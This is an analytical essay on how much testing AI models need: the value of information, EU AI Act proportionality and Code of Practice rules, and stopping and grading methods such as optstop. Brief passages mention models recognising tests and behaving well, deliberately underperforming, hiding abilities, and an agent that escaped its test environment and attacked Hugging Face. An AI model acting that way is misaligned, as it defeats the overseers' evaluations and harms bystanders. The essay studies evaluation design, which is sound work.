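The committee has a similar choice between 385 tasks with a cut-off of 15% and 112 tasks with a cut-off of 12%. Either way, a model whose true rate is 20% has about a 2.5% chance of passing. But a model whose true rate is 10% would be wrongly restricted about 1% of the time with 385 tasks and about 27% with 112. If a wrong restriction costs the developer $10 million, the 273 extra tasks save the developer about $2.6 million on average for such a model, so they are worth writing if they cost no more than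 roughly $9,400 each.

OIML's figures also suggest that much of the benefit of precision is fewer false alarms. For one manufacturing process with no guard band, measuring five times more precisely cuts the share of items that are good but rejected from 1.5% to 0.07%, and the share that are bad but accepted from 0.1% to 0.04%.

False alarms can do harm beyond lost sales. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that people may stop trusting an overly strict test and then ignore it when a real risk appears. When a score falls inside the guard band, the committee can also test more before deciding. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) treats the share of comparisons that an evaluator may leave unresolved as part of the decision policy, along with the threshold and the acceptable errors, none of which a confidence interval supplies.

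### Whether anyone acts on the result

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply the value of information to a firm that has already deployed an AI agent. If the firm can't repair the agent, or set its repair schedule in advance, evaluation has no value however large the sample. Evaluation also has no value if repairs are free and unlimited, because the firm would repair everything anyway. A firm that can make only one repair and suspects two faults gains by learning which is worse. Zhang and Esposito conclude that a firm can't judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget. They derived this mathematically and did not test it on the job-interviewing agent they studied.

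Some evaluators want their results to influence government policy. Wei (2025), in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about the approach at the think tank RAND, recommends choosing capabilities that would get policymakers to act if demonstrated. An evaluator might pass over the most worrying capability for one that fits officials' existing concerns and powers, such as export controls. The evaluator then chooses a method, and more realistic methods cost more. Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest, followed by open-ended questions, long tasks, and finally trials that measure how much a model helps people. Wei wants the results tied to a risk model, a threshold and possible countermeasures, because officials can't tell from a number alone what it means for the real world. He also worries that many small increases in danger will add up to a large one without anybody reacting.

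A demonstration can prompt action without informing it, though. A frightening one that would look the same with a safe model might spur officials to act, but it wouldn't help them tell whether the model is safe.

A dispute over Open Philanthropy's grants concerned whether capability tests inform decisions at all. In a call for proposals with an April 2025 deadline, Open Philanthropy offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $5 million, for work that included better capability tests. Its reasoning started from experts' disagreement about how capable AI will become. One way to deal with that disagreement is an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to take a step such as pausing training or tightening security if a model reaches a set threshold. People who doubt that models will ever reach the threshold can still support the promise. But such commitments depend on accurate measurement,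 and Open Philanthropy thought existing tests were inadequate. It wanted tests on which a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

A critic replied online that tests like Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning engineering, could not lead to any conclusion relevant to a decision. The critic thought developers' safety frameworks were for show and people already knew enough about current models to respond appropriately. A member of the funder's team answered that the two tests were imperfect but useful proxies for abilities central to cyberattacks and to AI that automates AI research. In the team member's view, the results weren't enough to determine exactly what to do, but they informed developers' policies and wider governance proposals and gave some evidence about how likely a catastrophe was. The team member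 conceded that such tests would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them.

Both could be right. With losses of 100 and 20, the test in the worked example has value only to someone who puts the chance of danger between about 4% and 62%. Anyone whose estimate is outside that range would make the same decision whatever the result. The critic's estimate seems to be well above it, so the critic has reason to call the tests useless, even though a regulator who is unsure has reason to pay for them.

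The criticism is stronger when applied to the commitments. If a developer would release its model whatever the results, the tests have no value for that decision, just as they have none for a firm that can't make repairs. The British and American AI institutes used tests from Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to examine models before release, but this doesn't show that a result ever changed a decision. Open Philanthropy's own list of open questions includes how anyone can be confident that a high score justifies action.

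*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) rejects the view that safety tests are close to worthless and examines which claims a given test can support. An evaluator can calculate this in advance from the harm rate, the sample size and the standard of evidence. A developer could use the same calculation before paying for a test to find out whether any result could justify a release.

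### Disputed figures and unlisted risks

The method requires probabilities and losses, and people dispute both. Raiffa and Schlaifer reply that decisions depend on such judgments anyway, and that writing them down makes the decisions less arbitrary. They complain that statisticians treat .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe" but, while saying that consequences matter, do little to account for them.

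The parties can often agree to buy a test without agreeing on the exact risk. In the worked example with a harm of 100, the test is worth 5.4 to someone who puts the chance of danger at 10% and 3 to someone who puts it at 50%. Anyone whose estimate falls between those should be willing to buy it at any price below 3. This helps less with catastrophes, because nobody can estimate the harm from an unprecedented disaster to within a factor of ten, and an error that large can change whether the test is worth buying. At a 1% chance of danger, the test is worth 5.84 if the harm is 10,000 and nothing if it is 100,000.

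As with harm ratings, a test's value depends on whose losses are counted. A developer that would bear only 1% of a harm of 10,000 would enter 100 in the formula and calculate that the test is worth nothing. The same test would be worth 5.84 to the public. A developer's own calculation is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much safety testing to require.

Misjudging how well the test works can do more damage. Suppose the chance of danger is 30% and the harm is 100, but the test catches only half of dangerous models, perhaps because some of them recognise the test and behave well. A developer who still believed the 90% figure and followed the results would lose 17.8 on average, compared with 14 for withholding the model untested. Checking the catch rate could then be worth more than adding tasks.

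A single result can also serve several decisions. If the test costs 6, a developer facing a harm of 10,000 wouldn't buy it for the release decision alone, because it is worth only 5.84 there. If the result would also help a hospital group decide how urgently to strengthen its defences, and that is worth 1, the test is worth buying for both decisions together. The committee can also reuse its hacking tasks on the next model. *From More to Better* (2026) makes a similar point about product teams, that a test of one debugging task may help developers fix a coding agent without ever deciding a launch. The paper still recommends that every evaluation have a clear role in decisions, partly because each extra one makes the whole set harder to interpret. That seems sensible, since almost any test could be useful to someone eventually.

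Unforeseen risks are the hardest case because Raiffa and Schlaifer's method starts from a list of the states and results that the decision-maker believes possible. An unlisted danger has no probability, so the formula assigns no value to finding it. Yet an evaluator reading transcripts of hacking attempts might notice a model doing something that no one had thought to test for. Raiffa and Schlaifer leave the choice of options to intuition and recommend formal analysis only where it is worth the effort, so an organisation can follow them and still set aside part of its budget for open-ended testing. It could check every year whether that testing had changed any decisions, although a year without a discovery would prove little about whether a search for rare dangers is worthwhile.

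## Weighing what a test reveals against its burden

A developer that would bear only a small part of the harm from its model has reason to test too little, so a regulator may have to order more tests. But the regulator doesn't pay for the tests it orders and has little reason to limit them. European Union law restrains it through the principle of proportionality, which requires that a public measure serve its aim, be no more restrictive than the aim requires, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs the benefit.

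Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate systemic risks such as large-scale cyberattacks. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, held workshops on how proportionality applies to the evaluations. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, sets out the results. Nine of its 22 authors work at the AI Office, but they wrote in a personal capacity, so their method isn't official policy.

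### Suitable, necessary and balanced

An evaluation is suitable if it reveals enough about a risk to be worth requiring. Mougan and colleagues call what it reveals its informational value and propose four criteria for judging it. A realistic evaluation reproduces the conditions of an actual attack, including messy data and incomplete information. A sensitive one detects meaningful changes in ability, which a test can't do if every model scores near the maximum or near zero. A specific one measures something relevant to the risk in question, such as a skill attackers need. A rigorous one follows measurement science and gives valid, reliable results.

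Precision is only part of rigour, so a hacking quiz with 10,000 questions could be very precise but neither realistic nor sensitive. How far a test must satisfy each criterion should be judged case by case, with advice from scientists.

If a less burdensome test would reveal at least as much, the more burdensome one isn't necessary and the regulator can't require it. Burden includes the money, computing, time and staff needed to develop and run a test. It also includes intrusion, so an inexpensive test can still be burdensome if, for example, it gives outsiders access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupts a service.

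Even a suitable and necessary test may be too burdensome for what it reveals, so the regulator also has to weigh its burden against its value. A more dangerous model justifies a more burdensome test, but the regulator should also consider how certain the danger is. If nobody has estimated the risk yet, the regulator can use early signs such as the training data, the likely number of users or a plan to let anyone download the model. The provider's size and capacity also matter, as does whether it caused its own difficulties. For example, a provider that left only a week for testing presumably couldn't object that a three-week test was too slow.

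EU courts allow regulators some discretion in complex technical assessments. A provider that objected to a test would probably have to show a clear imbalance, not just that another choice was also reasonable.

### The frontier

Mougan and colleagues draw these steps as a graph of informational value against burden. Each testing method is a curve, because an evaluator can run it with more tasks or better tools. Each point on the curve is one evaluation. A point lies on the frontier if no other evaluation reveals at least as much for less burden.

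The figures below are invented, and they are meaningful only if someone can score informational value from 0 to 100 and convert every burden into money. The minimum for suitability is 20.

| Evaluation | Burden | Informational value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking quiz | €5,000 | 10 | Unsuitable |
| Guided exercise | €20,000 | 35 | On the frontier |
| Long hacking quiz | €60,000 | 30 | Unnecessary, because the guided exercise reveals more for less |
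| 50 realistic tasks | €150,000 | 65 | On the frontier |
| 200 realistic tasks | €300,000 | 75 | On the frontier |
| Six-month trial with experts | €2,000,000 | 80 | On the frontier |

The expert trial counts as necessary because nothing cheaper reaches 80, even though it adds only five points for €1.7 million. In the balancing step, the regulator decides whether those five points are worth the money. It might settle for the guided exercise if a model had few users and weak skills, and insist on the trial if the model might be able to shut down a power grid.

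Going from 50 to 200 realistic tasks costs more than going from the guided exercise to the first 50, but adds only a third as much information. Real curves probably flatten in a similar way when evaluators only add tasks, because halving the sampling error takes four times as many tasks. The frontier also moves as tests improve. If someone built a set of realistic tasks that revealed just as much for €50,000, the regulator could no longer require the €150,000 version.

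### Three tests of hacking skill

Mougan and colleagues apply the steps to the case of a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three benchmarks that test a model on hacking tasks in a closed environment.

HonestCyberEval is the simplest of the three tests: the model receives the sections of code where the designers planted flaws. It is self-contained and cheap to set up and run. BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, so an evaluator can see where a model gets stuck, but it needs several connected computer systems and more computing power. CyberGym has the largest and most varied collection of flaws and realistically tests the whole process of finding and exploiting them. Its many instances of the same kind of task also give the strongest statistics. It appears to be the most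 expensive, although Mougan and colleagues give no prices.

HonestCyberEval works as a screening evaluation, a first test that takes few resources and helps decide whether to run one that takes more. A model that can't exploit a flaw when shown where to look is unlikely to manage it in an unfamiliar program with no hints. Success shows only that the model can do the easier part, since it might never have found the flaw by itself.

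Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a model could carry out the real attack, and that 98% of models that could do so would pass the screen, along with 60% of those that couldn't. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 1%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 29%. The 1% figure depends heavily on the 98%. If poor prompts or deliberate underperformance lowered that to 70%, a model that failed would still have a 16% chance of being dangerous.

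Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could, for example, require HonestCyberEval first, and BountyBench or CyberGym only if there were signs of higher risk. They don't say which result should trigger the next test, because that would depend on the model and the other evidence.

The case illustrates the method clearly but is weak evidence that it works, because no step eliminates a benchmark. All three benchmarks pass for suitability, partly because no early evidence shows that they lack sensitivity or rigour. An unchecked new benchmark could pass for the same reason. All three also have versions on the frontier, and Mougan and colleagues leave the final balance outside the scope of the case. One of these researchers, Vasilios Mavroudis, helped create HonestCyberEval, which is another reason for an independent comparison.

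### What the Code of Practice requires

A provider can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety and security rules. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign.

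Measure 1.2 sets out two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, the provider runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points it has chosen and justified beforehand. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training, or a decision to give the model new tools or more users. The provider also monitors the model after release and considers serious incidents. Depending on what it learns, it must broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one.

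A provider must do a full assessment before it first puts a model on the market, even if the lighter tests gave good results. It must do another if it has reason to think that something has seriously undermined its case that the risks are acceptable, such as new abilities, a different use, a near miss, or a much better testing method. It can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate.

In a full assessment, Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art and suit both the model and the risk. They must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Such testing partly makes up for a weakness of value-of-information calculations, which leave out the benefit of finding a danger that nobody has listed.

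Under Appendix 3, tests must be reproducible, their results must reflect the model and not a flaw in the test, and the findings must hold outside the test. Providers must try to elicit the model's full abilities, at least matching the skill of the people likely to misuse it, and must minimise the risk that it hides those abilities. Evaluators need relevant expertise, enough computing for long and repeated runs, and enough time. The appendix gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe to an existing one or the provider has searched early and found nobody suitable.

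The appendix doesn't set a sample size or a margin of error. A signatory knows roughly how many weeks its evaluators should have, but it has to work out for itself how precise their results must be.

The Code is stricter than the screening sequence in the *Science* paper, under which a regulator might ask only for HonestCyberEval. But the Code's introductory principles let a provider use a less advanced method than the state of the art if that method can conclusively rule out a risk. This exception might apply to a model that failed even the guided exercise in the table, provided the evaluators had tried hard enough to make it succeed.

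Appendix 2 has another shortcut, for a model similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks have already been found acceptable. The new model mustn't score higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks by more than a negligible margin of error. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies, the provider can skip the independent evaluation and some of the reporting.

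This shortcut can require a lot of precision. Suppose both models answer the same 600 questions, each gets about half of them right, and their results correlate at 0.5. The margin of error on the difference is about ±4 points, so a new model that scores one point lower could actually be three points better. Narrowing the margin to ±1 point would take about 9,600 questions. The appendix gives no figure for "negligible", but it lets providers disregard small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. So a provider would need to know how large a gain would be dangerous before it could work out how many questions it needed.

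### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on August 2, 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists fines among its powers. The office began with requests for information in late August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and precede any formal investigation.

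Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of the requests concerned independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press and still lacked an overall picture.

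These questions cover whether companies test their models, who does the testing and what went wrong. They don't cover how much testing is enough, so we can't tell from them how the AI Office would weigh what a test reveals against its burden in a disputed case.

The incidents affect when a lighter test is appropriate. In July, an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A light test that mainly identifies weak models would add little to what the attack had already shown about that agent. Under the Code, serious incidents and near misses are themselves grounds for a deeper assessment.

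Mougan and colleagues' definition of burden covers costs to the provider and disruption for its users, but it leaves out harm to bystanders such as Hugging Face, which was neither running the test nor using the model. More realistic tests often give a model more tools and more time, which could increase the danger to bystanders if the test environment is badly sealed. A regulator should include that danger when it compares a realistic test with a simpler one.

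The AI Office is working out who should do the testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a planned system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The office will also hold a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's staff, documents and unreleased models for an extended period. This access would probably reveal much more than a benchmark, but also be much more intrusive. The questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* include how much access is appropriate, how long it should last, and when a provider may redact the findings.

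Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone won't be enough. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and she says nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The Code partly does this, since signatories must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. But the public can't see those records, and companies that haven't signed the Code haven't committed to keeping or sharing them.

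### Judgment, small providers and precaution

The hardest part of the method is measuring informational value, which has no agreed unit. The table's scores from 0 to 100 obscure this difficulty. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure is enough. They want researchers to develop a set of measures for different aspects of informational value, and they accept that regulators will still have to judge which differences matter. The lack of agreement extends beyond evaluation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most advanced AI.

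The necessity step rules out fewer tests as a regulator compares them in more respects. Suppose 50 realistic tasks measure a model's success rate to within 14 percentage points, and 2,400 artificial ones measure it to within two. The realistic test is more valid and the artificial one more precise, so neither is at least as good as the other in every respect, and the regulator can't rule out either as unnecessary. The more respects the regulator considers, the more often this will happen. The regulator must then decide most cases at the balancing step, which depends most on judgment.

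Value-of-information calculations use expected loss avoided as their unit. Informational value, by contrast, can keep rising after the decision is clear. This would happen if a model was already far over the limit after 50 hacking tasks and the release committee still ran all 385. Mougan and colleagues avoid some of this waste by testing in stages and stopping once the evaluators are confident enough.

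Their approach has an advantage when nobody can estimate the loss from a catastrophe to within a factor of ten, because a regulator can still see that one test is both less burdensome and more informative than another. They ask researchers who develop evaluations to document each test's effectiveness and burden and compare them with those of other tests. These comparisons would at least help regulators discard the clearly inferior tests, though choosing among the rest would still take judgment.

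A €300,000 test is a minor expense for a company worth hundreds of billions but could be a large part of a start-up's budget. But letting the start-up use a weaker test for an equally capable model would give the public less protection from the same risk. This would matter even more if the start-up let anyone download its model, because it couldn't take back the copies.

The Code mostly avoids this. Small firms can give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help, but Appendix 3 doesn't set a lower standard for their tests. The rules may affect few small firms for now. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that the Act's threshold, which is based on training compute, could cover hundreds of models within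 a few years.

Mougan and colleagues respond to the danger of weak testing with the precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities and supports protective action while the evidence is incomplete. They write that the need to keep testing until evaluators have adequate confidence "carries considerable weight" against the burden of testing. A regulator that followed this advice would be reluctant to let a start-up stop early just because testing was expensive. But they don't define adequate confidence, and they give the need for more testing only considerable weight, so a large enough burden could still outweigh it.

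The Code has a firmer safeguard in Measure 4.1, which requires providers to leave a safety margin for the uncertainties in their assessment, including the chance that the tests missed some of what the model can do. In the release committee's example, which allowed for uncertain grading as well as sampling error, a model right at the 20% limit had about a 2.5% chance of passing either a 385-task test with a 15% cut-off or a 112-task test with a 12% cut-off. A start-up that could afford only the smaller test would save money but, because of the stricter cut-off, run a greater risk of having to restrict a harmless model. The margin protects the public only against errors that someone can estimate, and a start-up with little money for elicitation may not know how much ability its tests have missed.

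## Setting a precision target and stopping when it is met

The Code of Practice leaves each provider to work out how precise its results must be. In the statistical approach, an evaluator first sets a target uncertainty, then tests until the data meet it. The evaluator doesn't have to fix the number of trials in advance, which helps because the right number depends on things learned only by testing, such as the model's success rate and how much its answers vary from run to run.

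The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, offers a free tool called optstop for stopping an evaluation once it meets a precision target. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the institute built it because some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and a fixed plan keeps using tokens on estimates that are already precise. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method and its validation.

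### The stopping rules

The tool uses Bayesian statistics. It starts with a broad spread of plausible success rates and narrows the spread as results come in. From this it calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability (97% by default) if the statistical model is right. The evaluator chooses a maximum width, δ. If the interval runs from θ₁ to θ₂, testing stops when:

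θ₂ − θ₁ < δ

A δ of 0.05 therefore means about 2.5 percentage points either way.

For a single item, optstop stops repeating the question once its interval is narrow enough. For a group of items, usually one model on one set of tasks, it cancels all the remaining trials once the group's interval is narrow enough. The group calculation estimates a separate success rate for each item but assumes that the rates come from a common distribution, so the fewer runs an item has, the more its estimate is pulled towards the group's average. The group's score is the average of these estimates.

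The group rule probably causes most of the stops, because a five-point target would rarely stop any single question within ten runs. Under Pilditch's formula for pass-or-fail items, even a question that a model passes ten times out of ten has an interval about 25 points wide.

Some groups would need an impractical number of trials to reach the target, so optstop has a fallback rule. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops if the line is almost flat, because more data would then barely narrow the interval. A group that meets neither the target nor the fallback rule runs to its full budget. If a group stops under the fallback rule or runs to its full budget without meeting the target, the evaluator needs to report the width it reached.

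The tool also applies stricter stopping rules when a model almost never succeeds. A hundred failures in a row produce a narrow interval near zero, but a single success might be what the evaluator is looking for. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 0.05 effectively becomes 0.01. The fallback rule also becomes five times stricter.

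### The validation

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, covering three kinds of score, each at low, middle and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items, run ten times each, with a target width of 0.05 at 97% credibility. He ran every planned trial, noted where optstop would have stopped, and compared the score at that point with the score from the full run. For the writing tests, he varied performance by limiting how many tokens the model could write.

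| Test and model | Score | Trials used | Saved | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Pass or fail, about 5% | 318 | 84% | Narrow interval |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o | Pass or fail, about 50% | 815 | 59% | Narrow interval |
| MMLU, GPT-4o | Pass or fail, about 83% | About 460 | 77% | Narrow interval |
| WritingBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50 tokens | Rating from 0 to 10 | About 490 | 75% | Narrow interval |
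| The same, 500 tokens | Rating from 0 to 10 | 857 | 57% | Spread of ratings had settled |
| The same, 5,000 tokens | Rating from 0 to 10 | 152 | 92% | Narrow interval |
| The same, 50 tokens | Continuous | 54 | 97% | Narrow interval |
| The same, 500 tokens | Continuous | 142 | 93% | Narrow interval |
| The same, 5,000 tokens | Continuous | 100 | 95% | Narrow interval |

On a scale from 0 to 1, stopping early changed the score by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. For ratings, optstop tracks the most common rating instead of the average. One setting, 500 tokens, needed a special rule because no rating was clearly the most common. There, optstop stopped once it had measured the spread of the ratings precisely enough.

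The fallback rule stopped none of the nine. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data, with settings that made it far easier to trigger. With those settings, it saved 75–81% of trials whether the target width was 0.05 or 0.005, so a user who asked for ten times the precision would not have got it. Its behavior at the default settings is still unknown.

The savings look large partly because the original plan ran every item ten times, and AISI acknowledges that leaner designs would save less. Pilditch also calculated what a plain average of the same number of trials would have given. Over 100 random orderings, that average typically came within 0.017 of the full score on pass-or-fail tests and within 0.003 on continuous ones. An evaluator who guessed the right number of trials could have done about as well without optstop, so the tool's benefit is that it removes the need to guess.

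A stricter check compared the stopped and full scores item by item. Of the nine settings, six passed and three were inconclusive. The pooled estimate of the average effect of stopping was 0.0003, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.003. Two of the three settings with pass-or-fail results were inconclusive, and such results are so noisy that they contribute little to the pooled estimate. The estimate is therefore better evidence about scoring essays than about pass-or-fail tests such as hacking tasks. None of the nine settings involved an AI agent working through a long task, although the cost of such tasks was a main reason for building the tool.

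Evaluators can check the tool on their own tests before relying on it. AISI suggests applying it first to a finished evaluation, then running it alongside a full one without letting it stop anything, and only then switching it on. *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for AISI's testing software, explains that the log lists every skipped trial, so an auditor can review the decisions.

### Tested questions and new ones

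With simple random sampling, estimating a success rate near 50% with an interval 0.05 wide at 97% confidence would take about 1,880 independent trials. The GPQA run stopped after 815. It needed fewer mainly because Pilditch's appendix defines the group's score as the average over the items tested, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

If the variance were 0.15 between questions and 0.10 between runs, the values the official invented, then 815 trials spread over 198 questions would give an uncertainty from runs alone of ±2.4 points at 97% confidence, just inside the target. Including the uncertainty from the choice of questions would widen it to ±6.4 points. An interval of ±2.4 points would contain the model's success rate on the wider population of such questions only about 58% of the time.

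One of Pilditch's own simulations supports the same conclusion. Intervals meant to contain the population's true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. He attributes the gap to limited samples and to the indirect way the model estimates a population average, but the choice of items seems to explain nearly all of it. Differences between items added the same variance to the average as differences between runs, so an interval that ignored the item differences should have contained the true rate about 82% of the time.

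The runs in the continuous settings stopped before reaching every item. With 5,000 tokens, the stopped score differed from the full score by 0.022, close to the 0.025 that the target allows. On the 100 items that both scores covered, the difference was only 0.003, so most of the gap came from the 100 items that the stopped run never reached.

None of this matters to an office manager who cares only about 200 particular forms, and optstop suits that case well. But the official and the release committee want to know how a model would do on tasks nobody has written yet, so they need more tasks. A narrow interval from optstop could mislead them into thinking they already have enough.

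### Rare successes

The extra caution below 1% matters most for dangerous abilities, but the nine settings didn't test it, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic pass-or-fail data. In the hardest case, the true success rate was 0.65%. Without the extra caution, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With fivefold caution, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Stronger caution used most of the 2,000 trials for little further gain.

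For this check, though, Pilditch set the caution to start at estimates below 10% instead of the default 1%. An estimate of 2.7% is above 1%, so the tool might well have stopped after 120 trials at the default setting. An evaluator looking for a rare ability should probably raise this threshold. Even 910 trials may be too few, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 40% chance of no successes in 910.

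### The danger of checking repeatedly

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an ordinary 95% confidence interval may lose its guarantee when the results determine when to stop, because the guarantee requires the evaluator to fix the number of trials beforehand. Suppose the release committee stops as soon as its interval excludes the 20% line. If a model's true rate is exactly 20%, the chance of wrongly excluding it is 5% with one check but about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks, since each check is another chance for a lucky or unlucky streak to end the test.

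Statisticians avoid this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that, at the stated rate, every interval in the series contains the true value. The evaluator can then check the results after every trial and stop at any point. *CELEUS* (2026) presents such a method and finds that earlier methods that save money by testing only selected items generally lack this guarantee.

Pilditch relies instead on the Bayesian principle that updated probabilities depend on the data and the starting assumptions but not on the reason for stopping. This is a good answer for someone who accepts those assumptions. It doesn't guarantee how often the intervals will be right over many evaluations, and Pilditch says clearly that the tool guarantees only their width. Repeated checks also do less harm under a width rule, because a streak of successes or failures mostly moves the interval and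 narrows it only a little. A committee that wants to stop as soon as it has a verdict should use a confidence sequence, except when the result is as lopsided as 30 successes in the first 50 tasks.

### Choosing the most informative items

Adaptive item selection saves trials by choosing each question according to the answers so far, as some computerised school exams do. It relies on item response theory, in which the chance that a model passes an item is:

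P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The information an item gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the model has an even chance of passing. For the same a, an item the model passes half the time gives about five times as much information as one it passes 95% of the time.

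*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) repeatedly picks the most informative item and updates the ability estimate, so testing can continue until the estimate reaches a target precision. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to medical exams and stops once the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a chosen value, such as 0.316, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.90.

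Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried this on six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Where they could closely reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of models, they used at least 80% fewer items. A ranking would help the manager choose between suppliers, but it wouldn't help the committee compare one model with a fixed threshold. The method also requires each item's difficulty in advance, and Spagliardi and colleagues had results from 29 to 82 models on each benchmark. A new hacking test has no such earlier results, which is why optstop doesn't require them.

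*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, describes further drawbacks. Each model takes a different test, so results are harder to compare and reproduce. The selected items may not represent the whole benchmark unless the evaluator corrects for the selection. Telling closely matched models apart may also take almost the full set of items.

### Mixing cheap and expensive graders

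Sometimes the main expense is marking the answers. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) use a cheap grader, such as a small AI model, to mark every answer, and an expensive one, such as a human expert, to mark a random sample. Comparing the two sets of marks shows how far off the cheap grader is on average, and the evaluator corrects the score by that amount. This would correct for the lenient grader in the official's test, as long as the expert is right.

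Let c be the price of a cheap mark and C the price of an expensive one, V the variance of the expensive marks, and M the average squared difference between the two graders' marks. The best share to send to the expensive grader is:

p = √((c/C) × M/(V − M))

Suppose an expert mark costs $10 and a cheap one 10 cents, about half the answers are correct (V = 0.25), and the two graders disagree on 10% of answers (M = 0.10). The expert should then mark about 8% of the answers. Matching the precision of 385 expert marks would take about 2,100 cheap marks and 173 expert ones, and would cost roughly $1,940 instead of $3,850. If the graders disagreed on 20% of answers, the saving would fall to about 12%, and at 25% the cheap grader would be no use.

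The calculation leaves out the cost of producing the 2,100 answers that the evaluator marks. That is reasonable for the manager's summaries, which a model writes in seconds, but not for day-long hacking tasks, where writing the tasks and running the model cost far more than marking the results.

A more refined version gives the expensive grader more of the answers that the cheap one is unsure about. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to estimate how often GPT-4 answered people's questions better than Claude 2.1, with a larger AI model as the expensive grader. They reached a typical error of five points with about 40% of the budget the expensive grader would have needed alone. They already knew from comparisons of other models how reliable the cheap grader was. When they had to learn this by having the expensive grader mark the first 200 answers, the method reduced the error by less.

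### Dividing ratings between examples and raters

Human graders also disagree with one another, especially about whether a comment is toxic. With money for 1,000 ratings, an evaluator could ask one person about each of 1,000 comments or 20 people about each of 50 comments. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, simulated thousands of such choices using five real sets of ratings. It compared two simulated models, one that answered as people do and one that did the same with random noise added, and looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably show which was better.

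The best way to divide ratings between examples and raters depended on the measure. For agreement with the majority vote, many examples with one or two raters each worked best on most datasets. On a set of remarks that people in 21 countries had judged for offensiveness, this took 2,500 ratings. A measure that compares the full range of opinions needed only 1,000, but with 140 raters per example. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that around 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are divided to suit the measure, and that evaluators often need more than ten raters per example instead of the usual one to five.

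This advice needs some care, since 1,000 ratings at 140 per example cover only about seven examples. Seven were enough in the simulation because the noise affected the worse model on every example. A real model might recognise ordinary insults but miss coded ones, and seven examples could easily include no coded insults.

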